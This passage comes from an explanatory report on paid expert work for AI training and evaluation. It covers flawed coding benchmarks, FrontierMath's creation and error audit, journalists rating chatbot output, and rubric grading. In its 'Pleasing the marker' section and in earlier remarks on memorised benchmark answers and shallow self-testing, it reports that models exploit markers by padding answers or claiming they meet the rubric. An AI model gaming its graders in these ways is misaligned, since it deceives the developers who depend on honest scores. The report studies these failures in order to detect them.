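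The developers flagged 38.3 per cent of the tasks for incomplete instructions and 61.1 per cent for unfair tests. OpenAI rejected 68.3 per cent for these or other serious problems. It acknowledged that giving each reviewer a veto probably removed some good tasks. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks and published them as SWE-bench Verified.

One rejected task came from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user had complained that the library ignored a setting called copy. After a discussion, the project's programmers decided to phase the setting out and warn anyone who used it. The test required the exact wording of that warning, but the model was given only the original complaint, which didn't indicate that a warning was needed or how to phrase it.

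After the developers removed tasks like this, the share solved by GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, rose from 16 per cent to 33.2 per cent. The screened set had a higher proportion of easy tasks, which could explain some of the increase. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the developers had removed impossible tasks, not just hard ones.

By early 2026 the best models were solving about 80 per cent of the 500 tasks, and progress had slowed. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent:

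- In 35.5 per cent, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution did not need. One task asked for an improvement to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and the tests failed unless the solution contained a function named get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the instruction.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that the instruction had not requested. A SymPy task described one bug, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.
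- The other 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous flaws.

The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, where flaws are likely to be most common. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the full 500. If all the others were sound, a model that solved every fair task and no flawed one would score 83.6 per cent. The best published score was 80.9 per cent, so the benchmark had little room left to measure improvement.

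GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. One required a setting named edit_only, which the instruction did not clearly call for. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the setting from the published release notes of Django, a toolkit for building websites. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three could reproduce the original repairs or exact details of some tasks. Tests that require an unguessable name favour models that have memorised the project over capable models that have never seen it.

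OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark also drawn from the history of existing projects. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Reviews assisted by AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. Both covered only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so they would have missed any broken task it did not flag. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instruction specified a single space where the hidden test required two.

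Programmers wrote these tests to confirm one particular change and to find out if someone later broke it. They didn't intend the tests to judge other people's solutions to the same problem.

### What bad tests teach

Many flawed tasks only waste computing power, because every attempt fails. Tasks that a model can sometimes pass by guessing are more harmful. In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, Niederman, Yang and Erdil of the startup Mechanize argue that a model trained on many such tasks learns to predict what a hidden test will check and to neglect everything else.

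Their example is a pop-up window with a text box. A user clicks inside the box, drags the mouse to select some text, and lets go with the cursor just outside the window. In code written by models, the window often closes and the text is lost. An ordinary test would miss this fault because it would only open the window, enter some text, click the save button and check the result.

The explanation is plausible and follows from how the learning signal works. But Niederman and colleagues base it on experience rather than on an experiment comparing models trained on good and bad tasks. Their company also sells environments that it presents as better than scraped ones.

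### Tasks written to be graded

Vrdoljak and colleagues describe how an engineer can write a task from scratch. The engineer first submits a short draft with the repository and commit, the instruction, and a plan for grading. A reviewer must approve the draft before the engineer starts building. Reviewers reject drafts that dictate how to solve the problem or rely only on an AI judge. The engineer then builds the environment, the solution and the grader, and has a leading model attempt the task five times. AI may help set up the environment, but the idea and the solution must be the engineer's own. A senior engineer checks the finished task.

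Thirty-nine engineers contributed, but only 17 of them have tasks in the final 100, which Vrdoljak and colleagues chose partly for difficulty. The rejected tasks included four whose writers had never tested their own solution and one that was impossible. The median instruction is 148 words long, and the median solution changes 471 lines of code. Counting partial credit, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 63.7 per cent. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full marks in all five of its attempts.

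ExpertCrowd-SWE is for evaluation, but Mehta and colleagues trained a model on similar tasks. They gave Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, one round of reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks written by Surge AI's experts. Of these, 1,000 involved changing a repository and 700 involved other work on the command line. The model then improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried. Its score rose from 31.0 to 43.4 per cent on DeepSWE, which tests adding new features to existing projects, and from 67.4 to 82.0 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks.

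When the untrained model failed a DeepSWE task, it usually came close. Its median failed attempt passed 86 per cent of the tests for the requested feature. In one task with 20 requirements, it wrote nearly everything correctly but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put the functions where the instruction said and passed all 137. In the cases that the researchers read, the trained model was also more careful to test what the instruction asked for, while the untrained model had tended to test only the cases its own code already handled.

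Only 1,700 tasks produced these gains, less than a tenth as many as DeepSeek took from GitHub for V3.2. That is a good argument for buying well-made tasks, but it does not show that they work better than scraped ones, because Mehta and colleagues did not train a second copy of the model on scraped tasks. Surge AI also sells this kind of data.

### Longer jobs and what tests miss

Tasks have grown longer as models have improved. Erdil, Mechanize's chief technology officer, recalls that a year earlier most programming environments gave the model a precise list of requirements, because models often failed to meet even those. A founder told Barber and Denain that newer environments imitate how an engineer works, with GitHub, a code editor and the task tracker Linear. Kourabi and Patel describe combining a browser and an editor with the messaging program Slack, so that a simulated colleague can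 ask for a change midway through the job.

Some tasks now require a complete product. In Mechanize's GBA Eval, a model has 24 hours to write a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. Grading is straightforward in principle, because the console always produces the same pictures from the same game and button presses. The models could also watch a perfect imitation running to compare with their own. But according to Niederman and colleagues, most models only checked that a game started, and the more sophisticated ones pressed a button to get past the opening menu, but none played a game. Their programs typically started games well but went wrong once play began.

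Maintainers can also reject a program that passes all its tests. The evaluation group METR measured how often this happens in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed some of the original human solutions, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68 per cent of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI solutions that had passed the tests.

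Some rejected solutions were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not properly fix the bug, even though they had passed the tests. The models had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer normally would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share of solutions rejected may well be lower for current models.

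Good design is especially difficult to test, because its benefits often appear only when someone changes the code months later. Vrdoljak and colleagues told their engineers to ask "would you merge it?" about every solution. They had an AI judge assess some qualities that tests cannot capture, but they doubted its reliability and kept its role small. Its judgments make up 0.85 per cent of the benchmark's total marks, and nearly all the rest come from running the code.

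## Mathematics: the FrontierMath problem set

Mathematics is easier to grade than programming. When a problem has a single numerical answer, the grader only has to compare the model's number with the author's, and the model needs no repository or simulated office to work in. Most of the expert's effort goes into inventing a new, hard and unambiguous problem and getting the answer right.

FrontierMath is an unusually well-documented example of paying mathematicians for such work. OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI, the research group that forecast when public text would run out, to produce 300 problems (Tiers 1–3). OpenAI later paid for 50 harder ones (Tier 4).

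All 350 problems are evaluation data, but experts write training problems in much the same way. FrontierMath is therefore evidence of what experts charge, who controls their work and how often they make mistakes, though not of how much a model learns from training on expert mathematics.

### How mathematicians wrote the problems

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the problem set in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, including professors and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve. Each problem had to be unpublished and have an answer that a program can check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula. It also had to be "guessproof", meaning a model had less than a 1 per cent chance of guessing the answer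 without doing the mathematics. Other mathematicians then reviewed each problem for errors, ambiguities and shortcuts.

Epoch AI's job advert, *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, offered $300 to $1,000 a question, depending on difficulty, plus $2,000 a month for full-time writers. It estimated that a full-time writer would earn about $10,000 a month, which implies 8 to 27 accepted questions. At these rates, 300 questions would cost $90,000 to $300,000, before monthly pay and management. Applicants needed a doctoral-level background in mathematics and some skill in Python programming. They also had to review one another's questions and keep them off services such as Slack and Google Drive, in case they ended up in a future model's training data.

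A model taking the test can reason at length and run its own Python code. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it then submits a short Python function that must produce the answer within 30 seconds. The model scores one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise.

### One problem, step by step

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* gives several examples with full solutions. One, rated medium difficulty, concerns a sequence that begins 0, 1, 2, 3. Each later term is the sum of 198130309625 times the previous term, 354973292077 times the one before that, −427761277677 times the third most recent and 370639957 times the fourth.

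The problem is to find the smallest prime p that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7 and for which the sequence extends to a continuous function on the p-adic integers. In this number system, two whole numbers are close if a high power of p divides their difference. With p = 5, for example, 1 and 626 are close because they differ by 625, or 5⁴. The sequence extends continuously if positions that are close in this sense always have terms that are close too.

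The solution starts from a standard formula for the term at position n in a sequence of this kind, a_n = c₁α₁ⁿ + c₂α₂ⁿ + c₃α₃ⁿ + c₄α₄ⁿ. The four α's are the roots of the polynomial

x⁴ − 198130309625x³ − 354973292077x² + 427761277677x − 370639957.

The powers of a root change continuously with n only if the root leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. (The roots are not whole numbers, but mathematicians can extend the idea of a remainder to them.) The task is therefore to find a prime for which all four roots leave a remainder of 1.

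For such a prime, the product of the roots also has a remainder of 1, and their sum has the same remainder as 4. The polynomial's coefficients show that the product is −370639957 and the sum is 198130309625. So p must divide both of these numbers:

370639958 = 2 × 13 × 1453 × 9811

198130309621 = 37 × 673 × 811 × 9811.

The only prime in both lists is 9811. It leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Replacing every coefficient of the polynomial with its remainder on division by 9811 gives (x − 1)⁴, which confirms that all four roots meet the requirement.

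The grader checks only that the model submitted 9811. A model that guessed the rule about remainders could find the number with a short computer search, without proving the rule. Reviewers looked for shortcuts but could not find them all. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. It had apparently found a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

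### Who owns the problems

The ownership terms became public only after the mathematicians had done the work. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns all 300 original problems and can see the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50, for which it receives only the questions. Epoch AI can test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. In Tier 4, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 unpublished problems, with solutions, and Epoch AI shares the other 20 with no one.

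Epoch AI could not reveal OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission, which it got only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Even then, Epoch AI disclosed the funding but not the ownership or the access to solutions. Contributors and others complained. Mathematicians had followed strict secrecy rules to keep the problems away from AI developers. Many had not known that a developer was paying for the work and would receive it, and some might have refused to take part if they had.

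Epoch AI admitted that many contributors had been unaware of the arrangement. Its contract had not stopped it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor, and it said it should have done so more systematically. Tamay Besiroglu, one of its founders, added that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to name OpenAI. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they started.

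Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. Nat McAleese, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had not used them to guide the development of o1 or o3. One contributor asked how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept such a promise. Critics pointed out that a developer can benefit from a hard test without training on it, by testing experimental models and keeping whichever changes raise the score.

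The holdout problems, whose solutions OpenAI did not have, provide a partial check. A model trained on the solutions OpenAI owned should do better on those problems than on the holdout problems. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the holdout problems. In Tier 4, it solved 25 per cent and 55 per cent respectively. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The results give no sign that OpenAI trained on the solutions, but with only 53 holdout problems in Tiers 1–3 and 20 in Tier 4, the comparison could miss a modest effect.

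### The audit of June 2026

When FrontierMath was new, reviewers rechecked a random sample of its problems and found that about 1 in 20 needed correction. Besiroglu and colleagues considered this similar to the error rates of other major benchmarks.

The estimate was far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags appeared to be valid. By the time people had finished checking in June, the total had risen to 42 per cent:

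| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Problems left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

Errors were about as common in Tiers 1–3 as in Tier 4, so the difficulty of the hardest problems does not explain them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". A mistake in one condition can change the answer to an otherwise sound problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives an example from January 2026, when Epoch AI found a mistake in the wording of a public problem. Several models had correctly solved the problem as written, but their answers did not match the one on file.

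Human reviewers probably missed so many errors because checking an answer properly can mean solving the problem again, which may take days. By 2026, models could do this quickly and repeatedly. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes using models to audit another benchmark. Several models attempted each question eight times, and researchers compared the results with the author's answer. Experts also examined the questions. If the models keep agreeing on a different answer, the author may still be right, but the expert knows which question to check closely. The method would have been little use for FrontierMath in 2024, when no model could solve more than 2 per cent of the problems.

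After the corrections, every model's score rose but the rankings stayed similar, so the flawed version had ranked the models reasonably well while understating how much mathematics they could do. In October 2025, an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported that models had solved 57 per cent of the problems at least once, and concluded that less than 70 per cent were within reach of current models. The audit later found errors in 42 per cent of the problems, leaving 58 per cent sound. Models may have solved some of the flawed problems too, so the solved problems and the sound ones may not match exactly, but errors in the answer key probably explain much of the models' apparent limit.

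The same errors would do harm in training, where a wrong answer key marks correct attempts wrong and can reward one that repeats the author's mistake. A developer that bought the original 350 problems for reinforcement learning would have had to repair or discard 147 of them.

### Errors in other problem sets

Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark that Zhai and colleagues audited, has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and other subjects. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, they competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Most of the 2,500 questions therefore won no money, though contributors could be named as co-authors.

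Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba accepted only 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed the remaining 689 as uncertain. Models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a lower error rate in a narrower check of 99 physics questions, 16 of which had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

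The organisers' selection method probably let in more errors. Contributors submitted over 70,000 questions, and an automatic filter kept the 13,000 that leading models got wrong. If an author's answer is wrong, a model that solves the question correctly appears to fail, so the question passes the filter. If 5 per cent of the submissions had wrong answers and all of those passed, they would have made up about 27 per cent of the questions that reached human reviewers. The organisers have since released HLE-Rolling, a version that they keep correcting, for use when models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the score above which errors in the questions hide further progress.

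Omni-MATH has 4,428 olympiad-level problems taken from existing competitions, and many of its faults arose when the problems were copied. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes how a mathematician read the whole set twice. The team edited 647 problems, or 14.6 per cent, and marked 247 as unsuitable for grading against an exact answer. Of these, 115 asked for a proof and 61 relied on a picture, which was usually missing.

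The team found more wrong answers, which reading had missed, when it had two AI graders mark GPT-5's work and examined 100 cases in which the graders disagreed. In 11 of these, the reference answer was wrong or incomplete. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs but omits 9 and 2, which work because 17 divides 85, while GPT-5 gave the complete answer.

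Leaving aside errors in the dataset, Omni-Judge, the model built to grade Omni-MATH, was wrong in 96.4 per cent of the disagreements, mostly because it failed to recognise that two forms of an answer were equivalent. Replacing it with GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. FrontierMath largely avoids such grading errors because a program compares the answers as mathematical objects.

Some authors now look for errors while still writing. At the workshop described in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), contributors had to write out a full solution, even though it was not used in grading. This exposed mistakes in several questions. Many contributors also revised their questions or answers after seeing how models replied. A language model then reviewed every submission, and the authors rechecked the questions that no model had solved.

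### Is demand for written problems falling?

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that "math might be shrinking" as a subject for training tasks. Barber and Denain also quote the founder of an environment startup, who found mathematics tasks easy to create but less useful than others for improving a model's wider abilities. No sales figures accompany these two opinions, but later test scores are consistent with them.

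GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 per cent on Tiers 1–3 and 38 per cent on Tier 4 before the audit. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87 per cent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 per cent on Tier 4, using the corrected problems. Some of the gain comes from the corrections, but The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* notes that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.5, had scored below 10 per cent on Tier 4 at the start of the year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then reported 98 per cent on Tier 4, or all but about one problem.

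A model learns nothing from a problem it always solves, so developers of the best models have little reason to buy more problems like those in FrontierMath. Few mathematicians can quickly write much harder problems and also solve them.

Developers can also collect problems without commissioning them. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) describes a training set of research-level problems gathered by AI agents. Four doctoral students wrote 138 reviews of its problems, and 5 of the reviews (3.6 per cent) reported serious defects. The early estimate of FrontierMath's error rate was similar and proved far too low. The students also chose problems in areas they knew and rated whether the statements were clear and complete, which is easier than checking a solution.

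Epoch AI has meanwhile turned to unsolved problems. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows filled with 1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding one is very hard, but a program can check a proposed grid almost instantly. Some problems require a method that works for every whole number. For these, the open-problems edition of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* tests the method on large numbers for which no solution is known. This gives strong evidence but not proof, and the approach favours concrete problems over developing new theories. Epoch AI sells access to the checking programs. Its main cost is still paying mathematicians, who now formulate problems and help build the checkers instead of supplying answers.

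### Proofs that a computer can check

Most research mathematics requires a proof, which is much harder to grade than a number. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a two-day meeting at Harvard where experts graded proofs written by AI. Grading a single proof normally takes half a year or more. Even at the meeting, the experts disagreed about some borderline cases.

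Lean, a programming language for mathematics, avoids this work. The author writes the proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from accepted rules. The grader needs no reference answer, so an author's wrong answer cannot affect the grading. But someone must first translate the problem into Lean, and if the translation is wrong, a valid proof may solve a different problem.

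Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about the problems of Paul Erdős, selected 68 unsolved conjectures for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Each had to be important enough that a solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has 72 hours and $300 of computing to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean. Fifty of the Lean statements came from a public library maintained by Google DeepMind. Epoch AI used software to translate the rest, and Bloom checked each translation.

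All 68 conjectures were open in August 2026. By 29 October, 17 had solutions. Many of these came from the more than 700 proofs, including Lean versions, that OpenAI released that month. Models can now produce new mathematics, and a computer can check it, without a mathematician who knows the answer in advance. The same method could grade models' work during training.

Little is public about the training data behind these results. Epoch AI notes that the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model it tested was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the conjectures, so those models could not have memorised the solutions. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". That description does not specify how much of the mathematics in the model's training came from paid experts, the web or other models.

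## Journalism: paying reporters and editors to write for models

Developers who want models to write well need people to judge prose, because no program can check whether a news article is good the way Lean can check a proof. Journalists judge prose for a living, and many of them need the work. US news organisations cut nearly 5,000 jobs in 2024, 59 per cent more than the year before, according to a count cited in Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025).

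### What the journalists do

Most of the people in Nieman Lab's article worked through Outlier, a platform where freelancers pick up online tasks for AI companies. Scale AI owns it, and its customers include OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft.

Eliza Partika, a freelance reporter in California, usually works for Outlier in 30-minute blocks. She reads a real, anonymised conversation between a user and a chatbot such as Meta AI or ChatGPT, and rates the chatbot's replies against a rubric. If the user asked for a cover letter, she checks that it covers the experience mentioned in the job description, is grammatical and has a suitable tone. If the user asked what Hamlet's soliloquy means, she checks the answer against current interpretations. All the Outlier workers said much of the job was fact-checking, and many compared it to spot-checking the names and figures in a news story.

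The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a wider range of jobs. Khaleda Khan, a Canadian journalism graduate, spent six months at xAI working on its chatbot, Grok. She corrected transcripts of speech in different accents, marked unnatural phrasing, and traced how the model had arrived at invented facts about politics and crime. She called it "being an editor of a robot". Darius Osborne, who reviews AI-generated videos for Meta, feels that he isn't using his journalism skills at all. Bettina Blass, a German freelancer, helped the startup tisix.io build a tool that turns press releases and police alerts into news articles. She wrote its instructions, explaining conventions such as the inverted pyramid, which puts the most important facts first.

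Few of these jobs involve much original writing. Some adverts ask for "detailed top-tier original content", but the journalists mostly rated, checked or corrected what a model had produced. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a laid-off motoring journalist, critiques AI-written articles for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for AI developers. He spends 20 to 30 hours a week on this, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI human trainers weigh high pay against job risk*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Lambert's view that models now write better examples than most people can at scale would explain why developers mostly pay journalists to evaluate or correct text rather than write it.

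Pay varied widely. Most of Partika's projects paid $17 to $20 an hour, while Carla McCanna, who had just finished a master's degree in journalism, earned about $35 an hour and worked close to full time. Khan and Osborne earned more from AI companies than they could in journalism. Blass usually earned less, as did Bisma Farooq, an Indian freelancer who labelled data on commission for Invisible Technologies.

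The journalists also differed in how close they were to the developer. Khan worked at xAI, so she knew which model she was improving. Outlier's workers dealt with a platform none of them had heard of before 2024. Partika knew which chatbots had produced the replies she rated, but she was two steps away from the people training them.

### Why they accept and what they object to

Most took the work because journalism no longer paid enough. McCanna said that the magazine jobs she wanted drew thousands of applicants. Cory Clark, who had worked as a reporter and photojournalist in Philadelphia for more than a decade, stopped looking for freelance assignments and switched to Outlier. But in the summer of 2024 he struggled to find projects there and had to take another part-time job.

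Workers have also complained about the conditions. Some have accused Outlier of not paying them for hours they had logged. In January 2025 several sued Scale AI, alleging that the work had harmed them psychologically and that the company had given them too little support. Partika often comes across explicit or sensitive chats, which she has to flag instead of rating. Farooq disliked competing for assignments, felt that the work dulled her creativity, and eventually stopped.

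Journalists also worry that they are training their replacements. Celia Hack, a radio reporter in Kansas, posted a recruiter's message on Twitter and described it as an offer to "help make your journalism job become obsolete". Khan had the same worry while at xAI. When the company didn't renew her contract, she became a freelancer competing with the technology she had helped to improve. But McCanna, who saw models make mistakes every day, thought it would be a very long time before they could write like people. She was judging the models of early 2025, and blind tests of writing are less reassuring.

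### Turning editorial judgment into points

Having editors grade every article a model writes during training would take far too long. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared finished work from their own occupations, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. If a model attempts a task 64 times, an editor working at that speed would need more than a week and a half of full-time work to grade one round of attempts.

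With a rubric, the editor writes the criteria down once, and another model then marks every attempt. The usual formula is

score = points earned ÷ total positive points available.

Suppose the task is to write a news report of up to 250 words about a council's decision to close a swimming pool. The model receives the minutes of the meeting, a budget paper and a letter from residents. The table applies an invented rubric to three drafts.

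| Criterion | Points | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the decision in the first sentence | +8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gives the vote correctly, as 9 to 6 | +6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Attributes the expected saving to the budget paper | +5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Reports the residents' main objection fairly | +4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stays within 250 words | +2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Makes a claim that the documents do not support | −10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
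| **Total** | | 21 | 15 | −2 |

The positive points add up to 25. Draft A leaves out the residents but contains nothing invented, and scores 21 ÷ 25 = 0.84. Draft B has everything the editor wanted but includes an invented quotation from the mayor, and scores 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60. Draft C comes to −0.08, which the marker raises to zero.

If the editor had set the penalty at 3 points instead of 10, draft B would have scored 0.88 and beaten draft A, and training would have pushed the model towards the draft with the made-up quotation. Any penalty below 4 points would have had the same effect in this example. The rubric also deducts the same 10 points whether a draft contains one invention or five. An editor could fix that by deducting points for each unsupported claim.

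The last criterion is also limited, because a marking model can compare a claim with the three documents but can't check whether the documents are true. If the budget paper contains a wrong figure, an article that repeats it accurately gets full marks.

### HealthBench

The best-documented large set of rubrics covers medicine. OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how models answer questions from patients and health workers. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, or about ten per conversation. The physicians wrote most of these criteria specifically for individual conversations, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur in many.

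Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, show the marking of an answer from a medical assistant that their own company sells. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and that the patient's blood pressure is falling. The rubric has four criteria:

- tells the clinician in the first sentence or two to call for emergency help (+10);
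- fails to tell the clinician to call for emergency help (−10);
- mentions giving fluids (+7);
- recommends replacing the missing clotting factor and gives a specific dose (+8).

The assistant recommended fluids, mentioned clotting factor without a dose, and never said to call for help. It earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of 25, so it scored zero. If it had opened by telling the clinician to call for help, it would have earned 17 points and scored 0.68. Whoever wrote this rubric made that one sentence worth 20 points, which reflects a medical judgment about what matters most in an emergency that equally weighted facts would not have captured.

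### Training on rubrics

HealthBench is an evaluation set, but its rubrics can also guide training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI tested rubric-based training on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In the main experiment, GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions from reference answers. Qwen answered each question 16 times, GPT-4o mini scored the answers, and standard group-relative reinforcement learning adjusted the model.

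The trained model scored up to 31 per cent higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on overall marks from 1 to 10 that the marker gave without a rubric. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the gain was 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test. The science result is easier to trust because the correct choices are fixed in advance. GPT-4o mini marked both the training attempts and the HealthBench test, so some of the 31 per cent may come from learning what earns high marks from this particular marker.

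Gunjal and colleagues also compared rubrics from different sources. They used about 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and another 1,000 for testing, with these results:

| What the model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| An overall mark, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| An overall mark, based on comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer | 32.0% |
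| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did about as well as the best machine-written ones. This result is more credible because it runs against the commercial interest of Scale AI, which sells human labour. It doesn't make the experts unnecessary, because the machine-written rubrics lost about four points when the model had no reference answer to work from. A developer might therefore pay a physician for one good answer and use a model to turn it into a rubric.

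Machine-written rubrics also contain mistakes that an expert would probably catch. One question in the science training set asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The model that wrote the rubric copied the word and allotted 4 points for explaining what immulcifiers do.

Penalties seem to be particularly hard for a model to write. When Gunjal and colleagues removed them from the machine-written rubrics, the trained model's score stayed the same, at 37.2 per cent. They suggest that writing a good penalty means anticipating how a model is likely to fail, which often takes human experience. An editor who has caught many invented quotations would know to penalise them.

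### Pleasing the marker

The main objection to rubrics is that a model may learn to get higher scores from the marker without improving its work. This kind of reward hacking is harder to detect in prose than in code. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways it can happen. The marker may wrongly credit an answer with meeting a criterion, and training then reinforces whatever caused the mistake. Or the marker may apply the rubric correctly while the answer gets worse in ways the rubric doesn't mention, such as becoming long-winded or less precise. In one experiment, strong markers gave the trained model higher scores on the rubric but preferred the original model's answers when judging overall quality without it.

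*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same pattern. After training on rubrics, a model wrote answers four times as long and scored higher. But two other models that judged the answers without a rubric preferred the untrained version. One preferred it in about two-thirds of pairs, and the other in nearly all. In writing and dialogue, however, both judges preferred the trained model. Rubrics may therefore suit journalism better than this objection suggests, although both judges were AI models with their own biases.

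Models can also exploit a marker by praising their own answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found answers that simply claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric, and the marker could give these high scores. The answers were marked again with instructions to ignore such claims and to quote the supporting text for every criterion about content. At one point in training, all eight answers to the same question got full marks in 41.2 per cent of cases, and the model could learn nothing from those cases.

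Marking the same answers twice can reveal the problem during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes scoring answers every 20 training steps with both the usual marker and a stronger model from another developer. A usual marker that is always a little too generous produces a steady gap between the two scores, but if the gap widens, the model being trained is probably learning to exploit that marker.

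### How far AI markers agree with experts

On ordinary work, AI graders agree with experts almost as often as experts agree with one another. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had an AI grader judge which of two pieces of work was better. It agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time. The grader was less reliable on work from capable OpenAI models, perhaps because it was based on GPT-5 and models tend to favour their own writing.

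The gap in medicine is similar. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which describes a Japanese version of HealthBench, compares AI markers with physicians on 52 of the original English cases. It uses balanced F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising criteria that an answer meets and criteria that it misses. AI markers scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against one another.

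But these comparisons use answers from models that had not been trained to satisfy the marker, and training can make the marker less reliable. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a marker from the family used in training accepted answers that a different model rejected on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training. That share rose to nearly half afterwards. Different experts make different mistakes, but an AI marker tends to repeat the same one across thousands of attempts, which gives the model time to learn it.

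### Journalism in GDPval

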